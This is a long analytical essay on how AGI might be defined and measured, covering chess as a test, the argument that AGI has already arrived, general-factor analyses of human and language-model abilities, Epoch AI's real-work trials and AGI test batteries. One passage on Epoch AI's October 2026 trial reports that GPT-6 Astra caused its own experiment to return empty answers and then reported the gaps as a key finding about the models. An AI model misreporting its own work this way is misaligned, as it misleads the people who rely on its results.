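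A fair version of the chess test would then give the machine roughly what a human beginner gets: an explanation of the rules, some practice games and a teacher who points out mistakes. Only its play after the lessons would count, as under ARC Prize's definition. People improve quickly even with minimal feedback. When the workers in *H-ARC* learned only that an answer was wrong, a second try raised their success rate on the harder puzzles from 47.8 to 60.2 percent.

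Testers also have to decide what counts as teaching. Putting the lessons in a language model's prompt is close to what a human teacher does, but retraining the network on millions of games, as AlphaZero's developers did, is not. Someone who learns chess in March can usually still play in June, while a model may lose everything it learned when the conversation ends, unless its harness saves notes. An AGI defined by human-like learning should therefore still pass the test months after the lessons.

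The reply that people could learn a task also works only for modest levels of skill. Most adults could learn to play a legal and not completely foolish game of chess, but very few could become grandmasters, however good their teacher, so the reply doesn't justify requiring a machine to play at that level.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and one of Goldfeder's coauthors, sets a different requirement. The Decoder reports that in 2026 he argued that someone shows real intelligence by solving new problems without prior training, not through accumulated knowledge or learned skills. A machine that learns very well from training could still fail that test. Most people would fail it at chess, since even a clever beginner loses the first few games, so the test suits small puzzles better than skills that take people years to learn.

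### The argument that AGI is already here

In early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in Nature that AGI has already arrived, citing the limits of individual people. They started from the premise that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can.

In Johnson's account for the University of California, Chen says people wrongly expect AGI to know everything and solve every problem, when "no individual human can do that". Chen and three colleagues also deny that AGI must work like a human mind or exceed it. They sort the evidence into three levels. The first is adequate conversation and basic literacy, as in a Turing test. The second is expert work, such as winning olympiad gold medals or solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans ever achieve. They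 conclude that the leading models have already reached the first two levels.

According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen and his coauthors say that no single test is definitive but that evidence accumulates, as it does when we judge another person. They also answer several common objections by pointing to people. For example, they respond to the objection that models make things up by noting that people have false memories. They respond to the objection that models have no bodies by citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech without anyone thinking him less intelligent.

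The fact that nobody can do everything is a good answer to anyone who says that a model can't be an AGI because it loses to grandmasters. It is a weaker answer when the model fails at something nearly everyone can do, such as counting the letters in a word, because it doesn't explain why a machine can't do something easy. The definition says "almost all" tasks, so it allows some of these failures, but then it has to specify how many.

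The Nature article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* drew several published replies. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes it for slipping from general intelligence to AGI. The slip matters if AGI means matching experts in every field, because a machine could then be as generally intelligent as a person and still not be an AGI.

In the comments on Daily Nous, Daniel Story argues that they define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for a body as a bias toward humans. If controlling one's movements is a cognitive task, a mind without a body lacks part of what their definition requires. They could reply that controlling movement is only one ability, and that "almost all" leaves room for exceptions. Will Conner objects that Hawking's case shows little about systems without a body or goals of their own, since Hawking had both.

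The philosopher Tim Maudlin challenges the claim that we should judge machines by the same evidence as people. Chen and his coauthors point out that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than the models have already provided. Maudlin replies that when a person answers a question without help, we have good reason to think they found the answer in roughly the way we would, because we know they have a human brain, but that this reason doesn't apply to a computer.

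In terms of Bayes' rule, we have a very high prior that an adult has general intelligence, so a short conversation is enough. Someone who is unsure about a machine can fairly ask for more evidence to reach the same confidence. Maudlin's point justifies that request, but it doesn't justify asking the machine to do things that ordinary people can't.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that high benchmark scores are not sufficient to show general intelligence, though they accept that such scores are presumably necessary. One of their examples is a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason abstractly.

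The other main example from Quattrociocchi and colleagues compares how people and language models rated the reliability of news outlets. The final ratings often agreed, but when there was little evidence, people hedged and the models stayed confident. They take this to show that similar behavior can come from different processes. But confidence is part of behavior too, so a better behavioral test would catch this failure.

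They also say that current models handle novelty poorly and depend on people to set up and check their work. GPT-6 Astra's later success on hidden games counts against the first claim, at least for small grid worlds. The second claim is harder to test with a benchmark, because people have already set up the task for the model.

Another dispute is about whether the speed of learning matters. Chen and his coauthors say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. Elisa Freschi answers on Daily Nous that this comparison doesn't extend to the enormous gap between the little language an infant hears and the billions of examples a model needs. Chen and his coauthors are right if general intelligence is defined by skill alone, but under ARC Prize's definition, which is based on efficiency, a gap as large as the one Freschi describes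 would disqualify a model.

### Is human intelligence general at all?

Chen and his coauthors assume that people have general intelligence. Kenny Easwaran, another commenter, quotes them as saying that the opposite view is coherent but too far from most discussion of AI to consider.

LeCun had defended that opposite view a few weeks earlier. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", because humans are specialized and only feel general to themselves. He gave chess as one example, saying "we suck" at it because people don't have the memory to search a large tree of moves as computers do.

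Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with *universal* intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree. But he argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, and so could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that humans could invent chess at all, and that Carlsen could play it so well with a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering.

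Goldfeder, LeCun and their coauthors answered in February 2026 that Carlsen seems good at chess only because we compare him with other humans. By any objective measure, they argue, he is bad at it, because programs that play far better are now fairly easy to write. They add that even if the brain could compute anything in principle, limited time, memory and attention let people handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

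The chess example is weaker than the rest of LeCun's case. It shows that machines outperform people at one task, but generality depends on how many different tasks someone can do. A decathlete would still be the most versatile athlete at a competition, despite losing to a specialist in nearly every event.

The argument about possible problems is much stronger. Suppose a rule sorts black-and-white grids of 5 by 5 squares into two piles. There are 2²⁵ such grids, or about 34 million, and each can go in either pile, so there are about 2 to the power of 34 million possible rules. Almost none of these rules has a pattern, so to learn a typical one, a person would have to memorize the right pile for every grid. People do well on ARC puzzles because the designers chose rules that make sense to people, such as falling and stacking.

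Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines doesn't remove this limit. With enough paper, someone could work through Deep Blue's calculations by hand, but at one position a minute, the 36 billion positions of a single three-minute search would take nearly 70,000 years. A laptop is also approximately a Turing machine, and it won't learn anything until someone gives it a program that learns. So being able to compute anything in principle isn't enough for general intelligence in the sense that matters here. His point that people invented chess is stronger, because it shows that they create new kinds of problems as well as solving old ones.

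Much of the dispute is about what "general" means. LeCun measures people against every possible problem, while Hassabis is impressed by how far people have gone beyond the problems they evolved to solve. Although Hassabis considers humans general, he said in January 2026 that the AI systems of the time were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026).

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do and can also fill gaps in what people can do. Under this standard, a task that nobody can do can be a fair test if it is important, whereas under the three human standards it never is. If chess is important enough to include, a machine that learned to play only as well as Carlsen would fail, because it has to learn to play better.

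## Whether success on one task predicts success on others

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so there is some basis for the common assumption that a good chess player is clever in other ways too. A machine's success can give the same impression, which is one reason a pass often seems to prove more than it does. Among machines, whether success on one task predicts success on others depends on which machines one compares.

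### The general factor in people

In 1904, the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who scored well on one mental test tended to score well on quite different ones. Researchers measure this with a correlation, r, which is 1 if two sets of scores rise in perfect step, 0 if they have no such relationship and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises. They can also use r to predict one score from the other. Someone who scores two standard deviations above average on one test (about the top 2 percent) should on average score 2r standard deviations above average on the other.

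Here are some invented correlations between four tests.

| | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Puzzles | | | 0.30 |

Spearman explained such tables by supposing that every score depends partly on one ability that all the tests share, now called the general factor or *g*, and partly on something specific to the test. Factor analysis estimates how strongly each test depends on the shared factor, a number called its loading. If two tests have nothing in common except the general factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings. Three correlations are then enough to work out the loading of vocabulary:

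(vocabulary loading)² = 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8.

The same method gives loadings of 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for puzzles and 0.5 for memory, and multiplying these in pairs reproduces the whole table. Real data never fit this neatly, so researchers look for the loadings that come closest to reproducing the correlations, and add a second or third factor if a single factor leaves too much unexplained.

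The square of a test's loading is the share of the variation in its scores that the general factor accounts for. Here that share is 64 percent for vocabulary and 25 percent for memory, and the average over the four tests is about 44 percent. In real studies of people, one factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent.

A general factor doesn't have to correspond to any single thing in the brain. Godfrey Thomson, a rival of Spearman's, showed that tests could correlate simply because they draw on some of the same small, unrelated abilities. Suppose there are 100 such abilities and each test uses 60 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 36 abilities, which produces a correlation of about 0.6 without any general ability. One score still helps predict another, whichever explanation is right.

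### Chess skill and intelligence

Chess skill is a fairly weak predictor of other mental abilities, even in people. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016) combined the results of earlier studies in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* and found a correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The correlations with general knowledge, short-term memory and processing speed were similar, between 0.22 and 0.25. The correlation was higher for numerical ability, at 0.35, and lower for visuospatial ability, at 0.13.

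With a correlation of 0.24, chess skill accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in reasoning. A player in the top 2 percent at chess should be about half a standard deviation above average in reasoning, or an IQ of 107 on a scale where the average is 100. If the scores follow a bell curve, roughly three in ten of these players would reason worse than the average person in the sample.

The correlation was even lower, 0.14, in samples of ranked players, but intelligence may still matter at the top. Burgoyne and colleagues suggest that strong players may be a "winnowed distribution" (quoted in the American Council on Science and Health's *Chess Success*), meaning that nearly all of them are fairly bright. Similarly, height does little to predict which professional basketball player will score the most points, because the short people never became professionals.

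### From people to machines

These correlations don't apply to Deep Blue, which played chess better than any person and could do nothing else. A correlation describes the group it was measured in, and these were measured in people, who all use similar brains for talking, counting, finding their way home and everything else. An engineer can build a machine with only one of these skills, so its success on one task need not predict success on others.

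Among narrow programs, success at one task can predict failure at others. If a chess engine, a translator and a calculator each score 1 on their own task and 0 on the other two, the correlation between scores on any two tasks is −0.5.

Language models are more like people in this respect, since the same network plays chess, translates and does arithmetic. Several research groups have therefore applied factor analysis to them, treating each model like a person taking a set of tests.

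Burnell and Hao (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, studied 29 models and concluded that their capabilities were "not monolithic". They found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. But 29 models is a small sample for factor analysis, and Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that the three factors' fit to the data fell short of the usual standard in social science. Models that did well on one test still tended to do well on others, with an average correlation of 0.56 between tests.

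Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample for *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). They began with 3,862 models on a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates and other redundant models. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and the scores fit one general factor plus a smaller one for knowledge, reading and writing. Ilić and Gignac had hoped to sort the tests into the categories psychologists use for people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get a good fit.

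Later studies mostly agree with Ilić and Gignac. Kearns describes a 2024 study by Ruan and colleagues that used principal component analysis, a related method that finds the weighted total that captures the most variation in scores. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) used the same method on eight tasks in Danish and found that a single component accounted for 75 percent of the variation. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor also accounted for 75 percent, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76.

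| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and Hao | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor accounts for 66% of the variation |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | First component accounts for about 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor accounts for 75% |

The research group Epoch AI has turned this pattern into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks. It uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, so models can be compared even if they took different tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a model's index predicts its individual benchmark scores very well. "Claudiness" is a joking name for the main factor the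 index leaves out, which is how much a model resembles Anthropic's Claude.

Epoch AI also compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. So a model's rank in mathematics predicts its rank in another subject almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

That helps with prediction but makes it harder to measure mathematical ability in particular. Kearns explains that scores on two mathematics tests should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with scores on a geography quiz. If they don't, there isn't much reason to think the tests measure anything specifically mathematical.

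The number of factors found also depends on which tests are used. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, psychologists took decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence, and the lack of a similar set for AI helps explain why Burnell and Hao found three factors while Ilić and Gignac found one. Ten written exams could easily produce a strong general factor across those exams, but it might not predict how well an AI edits a video.

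### Big models and small ones

One factor accounts for more of the variation in test performance among language models than it usually does among people, but this doesn't mean that language models have more general intelligence. The models in Burnell and Hao's sample ranged from 410 million to 530 billion parameters, a roughly 1,300-fold difference. Testing them together is a little like testing a group of people ranging from toddlers to adults, in which almost any two abilities would correlate because both grow with age.

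Differences in model size alone can make scores on two tests correlate. Suppose half the models are small and average 30 percent on both an arithmetic test and a French test, while the other half are large and average 70 percent on both. Within each half, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 points, and arithmetic scores are unrelated to French scores. Across all the models, the correlation between the two scores is 0.8.

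Training data can have a similar effect. A developer who collects twice as much text usually gets more arithmetic, French and law, and perhaps some of the benchmark questions. A model could then do well on every test because its training data covered the material in each one. Ilić and Gignac ask in their subtitle whether their results are signs of "artificial general intelligence or achievement", and by achievement they mean what a system has learned from its training. The correlations alone aren't enough to tell which.

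Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ in performance on almost any task, so analyzing them together raises the correlations even between benchmarks that rank current models differently.

Kearns thinks the general factor in these studies is mostly a stand-in for size. In a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects several capabilities, and those capabilities, plus some measurement error, determine the scores. The dominant factor disappeared once the calculation allowed for size. Kearns's model was also better than Ruan and colleagues' method at predicting scores on tests left out of the calculation.

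Even if Kearns is right, the models may still have a general ability, because their size could produce it. Children's abilities grow with age, and we don't conclude from this that the abilities are unreal. Size also accounted for only 25 percent of the variation in the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's sample.

The reason scores on different tasks are correlated matters most when someone trains for one of the tasks. Among primary school children, shoe size predicts reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better, but buying a child bigger shoes won't help them read. Similarly, a developer who trains a model for one benchmark can raise its score on that benchmark without improving much else, and that score then stops predicting scores on other tasks.

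Ruan and colleagues provide some of the better evidence that the pattern is useful. They used models' scores on seven benchmarks to predict their results on harder tasks outside the set, and used weaker models to predict how stronger ones would do. These predictions were more accurate than ones based only on model size or computing power.

### Uneven abilities

Benchmarks that distinguish strong models from weak ones may be of little help in ranking the strongest. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall index of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an index of 164. In software engineering, Fable leads with 167 to Astra's 164.

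In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that tests meant to measure intelligence don't predict practical performance. They compared models' results on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with their results on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Models that did better on the ARC puzzles weren't always the ones people preferred, and they weren't reliably better at practical tasks such as answering questions, extracting information from text and coding.

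The evidence consists of charts, so it is hard to tell how weak the relationship is. People may also vote for an answer because they like its tone, so a more capable model can lose. The results are a good reason not to treat a puzzle score as a measure of usefulness, but they don't disprove the correlations that Epoch AI found across many more benchmarks.

Dhar and colleagues would drop the idea of a hidden "intelligence" and measure generality directly, as average performance over a range of tasks. They illustrate this with three engineers building robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot for all three sports and succeeds. The second trains one only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third tries to give a robot "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make incompatible demands. But Dhar and colleagues assume this last result without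 demonstrating it, and in people, fitness and coordination carry over from one sport to another.

Dhar and colleagues point out that two models can have the same average score even if one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails some trivial ones. Passing a hard test predicts success on easier tests only for the first model. They therefore also measure a model's generality by how tightly its successes cluster along a scale of difficulty. By their formula, though, a model that can do everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder is eight times as general as one that can do everything up to difficulty 4, so the measure means little unless we also know how much a model can do.

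### Epoch AI's own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested the link between benchmarks and practical work by giving six models 11 of its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees, and a score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

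Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65 percent each. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models. Fable was given many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

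Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the employee standard on any task. A top ranking on the index therefore didn't predict a pass.

This evidence comes from one organization and a few tasks, and the absence of any passes partly reflects how Epoch AI chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues say they removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt.

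The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, including architecture, animation and audio, and its measure of success is whether a paying client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 percent of the projects, up from 2.5 percent for the best system when the benchmark came out. Models improved on this benchmark as they improved on others, as we would expect if there were a general factor, but Fable 5 still failed about five projects out of six.

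These two facts are compatible because a correlation shows which models tend to do better, not whether any of them does well enough. Suppose five models score between 91 and 95 percent on an exam and between 2 and 16 percent on freelance projects, and they rank in the same order on both. The rankings correlate perfectly, even though every model passes the exam and fails the projects.

A person's success on one task usually also lets us guess how well they will do on others, because most people find roughly the same things easy. Someone who can prove a new theorem can almost certainly tell when a chart is too crowded, but a model that can prove one may not be able to. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defined as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but finds that the model still falls well behind people in parts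 of many tasks.

### What to expect on an untested task

One good benchmark result can predict more about a language model than skill at chess predicts about a person. Suppose a model scores two standard deviations above the average model on one benchmark, without special training for it. Given Epoch AI's correlation of 0.68 between categories, the model should score about 1.4 standard deviations above average on a benchmark in another category. If scores follow a bell curve, it has only about a 3 percent chance of scoring below average on that second benchmark, while the strong chess player has about a 30 percent chance of being below average at reasoning.

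But the average includes older and smaller models, so a model that beats it may still be unable to do the task. The calculation also works only for tasks like those in the benchmarks. A high score in a mathematics competition is good evidence that a model will do well on another mathematics test and fairly good evidence that it will do well on a law exam, but poor evidence that it can make a chart Epoch AI would publish.

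Chess was an especially bad guide to general capability among the language models of 2023. GPT-4 was worse at chess than GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, but better at most other things.

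## Test batteries and open-ended criteria

Performance on one task is weak evidence of performance on others, so several researchers have tried to build a sufficient test by combining many necessary ones. The strictest version requires a system to pass all of them.

### Twelve tests with no failures allowed

*AGITB* (Šprogar, 2025) presents a program that checks twelve requirements for AGI. The tests use no words or pictures. A system receives a row of ten bits, such as 0001001000, and has to predict the next row. Some tests check whether it can learn a repeating sequence, or recognize a familiar one in which a single bit is wrong. In the generalization test, it receives patterns that move one place to the right at each step, then has to predict where a new pattern will go. Nine of the tests use random inputs and run 5,000 times each. A system that fails any run of any test fails the whole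 set.

Šprogar doesn't claim that passing is sufficient, but the first version of the paper said that brute force and memorization couldn't pass the tests. A sequence of seven rows has 2⁷⁰ possible versions, far too many to store.

A later version reports that Šprogar built a learner that passed all twelve tests, though it is "not intelligent in any meaningful sense". The learner combined a small neural network with statistics about which bits tend to follow which, and was built to favor explaining a change as a shift of the whole row. No part of it referred to a particular test, but Šprogar had tuned it against its earlier failures. Keeping the tests secret would make such tuning harder, but Šprogar wants developers to be able to read and use them in their own work.

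Šprogar also writes that a narrow system that met all twelve requirements would refute the claim that they are necessary for general intelligence. But such a system would only show that the requirements aren't sufficient, just as Deep Blue showed that playing chess well isn't sufficient. A general intelligence that failed at least one requirement would refute the claim that they are all necessary.

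An AGI could fail a test that requires it to have brain-like limits. One such requirement is that a system must be unable to learn a sequence in which the same bit is on twice in a row, because neurons can't fire twice in immediate succession. A machine that could learn that a light stays on would fail. Another requirement is that a system must eventually run out of capacity, so that it can't learn a sequence that a fresh copy could. A machine with a very good memory might fail because it never reaches that point. These limits may be facts about brains, but there is little reason to expect every AGI to share them.

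### The cost of requiring every pass

Even well-chosen tests produce false failures when a system has to pass them all. Suppose an AGI passes each of ten tests 95 percent of the time, and its result on one test doesn't affect its results on the others. The probability that it passes all ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

so it fails at least one test in 40 percent of attempts. To have a 95 percent chance of passing all ten, it would have to pass each one 99.5 percent of the time. AGITB is much stricter, because its nine random tests add up to 45,000 trials. For a 95 percent chance of getting through them, a system could fail only about one trial in 880,000.

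Passing every test in a battery is strong evidence that a system is an AGI. If a system that isn't an AGI independently has a 50% chance of passing each of ten tests, it passes all ten only about once in 1,000 attempts. A more lenient passing rule reduces false failures but allows more false passes.

| Rule for ten tests | AGIs that pass | Other systems that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Likelihood ratio of a failure |
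|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all ten | 60% | 0.1% | 613 | 0.40 |
| Pass at least nine | 91% | 1.1% | 85 | 0.09 |
| Pass at least eight | 99% | 5.5% | 18 | 0.01 |
| Pass all ten, with two tries at each | 98% | 5.6% | 17 | 0.03 |

If the tester requires all ten passes, failing the set is weak evidence against AGI, even though each test on its own is close to necessary. The rule also ignores how many tests the system passed. A system that passes nine of the ten fails the set, but with these numbers that result multiplies the odds that it is an AGI by 32, which raises a prior probability of 10 percent to 78 percent.

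The figure of one false pass in 1,000 depends on the tests being independent, which they often aren't. Šprogar's learner passed twelve tests because one designer had prepared it for all of them.

### Ten abilities and one score

A tester can also average the results, so that one failure lowers the score without deciding the outcome. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and many colleagues took this approach in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult".

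To make this measurable, Hendrycks and his colleagues use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of factor analysis. They took ten broad abilities from it and gave each one 10 percent of the total score. Each ability has its own tasks, none of which is chess. For long-term memory storage, for example, a system might have to recall an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day.

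| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
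| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The website of *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores for only these two models in August 2026.

The total can hide a missing ability. Hendrycks and his colleagues describe a system that could score 90 percent overall but zero for storing memories. Such a system would be very capable but would remember nothing from earlier conversations. They therefore recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine, which is limited by its weakest parts. If that comparison is right, a system's lowest score, which for GPT-5 is zero, matters more than its average.

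"A Definition of AGI" sets the threshold at a score of 100 percent, which raises the same problem as requiring a system to pass every test. According to the paper, this score represents someone who has mastered everything in the tests, not just someone with a college degree. Most well-educated adults would therefore fall short, even though the definition is based on them. Lowering the threshold to 90 percent would let more of these adults pass, but it would also let a machine with no memory pass.

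The total also depends on the weights. If knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning each counted for 20 percent and the other six abilities shared the remaining 20, GPT-5 would score 79 percent. If memory storage counted for half and the other nine abilities shared the rest, it would score 32 percent. Aguilera Briones points out that psychologists settled the list of abilities without AI in mind, but that whoever applies it to machines still chooses the weights and how to combine the scores.

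*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to "compensability", letting strength in one area make up for weakness in another. One way to reduce it is to use the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the result zero, so GPT-5, which scores zero on memory, gets zero overall. If GPT-5 could do 1 percent of the memory tasks, its geometric mean would rise to 39 percent. A tester's decision about one borderline answer could account for most of that increase.

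The zero for memory is partly a matter of judgment. A model can keep a long record of a conversation, or save notes in a file and read them later. Hendrycks and his colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say they hide a weakness. They have a point that the workarounds are expensive and may not suffice for projects that last for weeks. But people also keep diaries and shopping lists, and GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when its harness let it keep its reasoning. A tester has to decide whether the notes count as part of the system, as with a chess engine.

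### Adding up every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoid choosing ten abilities by including every environment that a computer could simulate. They define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, scaled so that the maximum is 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) summarizes the formula as a sum over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more.

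Suppose the shortest program for chess is 1,000 bits long. Chess then has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, so the difference between scoring zero and playing perfectly changes an agent's total score by at most that much. Playing chess well is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score. The formula has no cutoff for AGI, but if someone set one, chess could determine whether an agent passed only if the agent's score was already within about 10⁻³⁰¹ of the cutoff.

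Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would get a very low score. They compare it with a simple program that records which actions have led to rewards and usually repeats the best one. This program would be hopeless at chess, but it would score higher than Deep Blue because it could learn something in a great many environments. They also point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

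Using many environments reduces the effect of bad luck. In one example, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player gets the note for saying yes and loses it for saying no. An intelligent player soon says yes every time, not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says it in the 13th round. A player who misses the pattern might say no in that round and survive. The worse reasoner gets the better result here, but good reasoning should improve results across many environments.

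Nobody can calculate the score, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can compute the complexity, K, of every one. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few simpler ones. The ability to run a school would therefore affect the score about as little as the ability to play chess.

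The other problem is that K depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, and that this number is small for reasonable languages. But each extra bit halves the weight, so even a modest difference can matter a lot. If a language had a one-bit command for chess, chess would have a weight of one half, and Deep Blue would rate as highly intelligent. Choosing a language may look like a technical detail, but it still means choosing the weights.

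### Lists of feats published in advance

If critics publish a list of achievements that would change their minds, nobody can accuse them of moving the goalposts later. The forecasting site Metaculus needs such a list for its question about when the first general AI system will appear. A single system has to meet four conditions:

- It must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges do their best to expose it.
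- It must direct a robot to assemble a detailed model car from ordinary instructions.
- On a knowledge test with 57 subjects, it must average at least 90 percent and score at least 75 percent in every subject.
- It must solve at least 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

Leading models can already average more than 90 percent on the knowledge test, but a model could wrongly fail because of the minimum score for each subject. In 2024, researchers found errors in more than half of the virology questions they checked, so a model could know the right answers and still get a low score. The programming problems are now easy compared with the work that models do for software companies. It is harder to tell whether models can pass the Turing test, because Jones and Bergen's longest games lasted only 15 minutes.

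Whether a machine passes a test for AGI can depend on which tasks the test includes. A machine could do every office job and still fail to assemble the model car. Hendrycks and his colleagues deliberately exclude physical skills, so the same machine could score 100 percent under their definition. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* reports that in February 2026 the Metaculus community gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033. Readers need to know what the forecasters counted as AGI to interpret those figures.

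In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus is a well-known skeptic of generative AI, and Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. Brundage needs about a 91 percent chance of winning to break even, so Marcus could take the bet even if he thought he would probably lose.

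A panel of judges will decide the result, so there is no official verdict yet on which tasks AI has done. The table lists some relevant evidence for each task, much of it from *A Definition of AGI* and from AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests.

| Task | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters | In 2025, GPT-5 got 1 point out of 4 for visual working memory, which includes understanding long videos |
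| Answer questions about a new novel | GPT-5 got full marks for reading comprehension |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | GPT-5 got no points for avoiding invented facts |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | GPT-6 Astra did very well on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, which are simpler than most video games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | As for biographies |
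| Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines | GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line |
| Write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize | Depends on the judges' taste |
| Write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar | Depends on the judges' taste |
| Make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize | An internal OpenAI model produced a computer-checked proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow |
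| Turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check | GPT-6 Astra did this for the Navier–Stokes proof |

The evidence is strongest for the mathematical task, although converting one famous proof doesn't show that a model can convert arbitrary proofs. The evidence about invented facts is over a year old, and newer models may do better.

The bet is a reasonable necessary test for AGI only if AGI means more than ordinary human ability. Readers of Marcus and Brundage pointed out that hardly anyone can write a prizewinning book or screenplay or make a Nobel-worthy discovery. Someone who could do the other seven tasks would be remarkably capable but would still be one short of the eight required.

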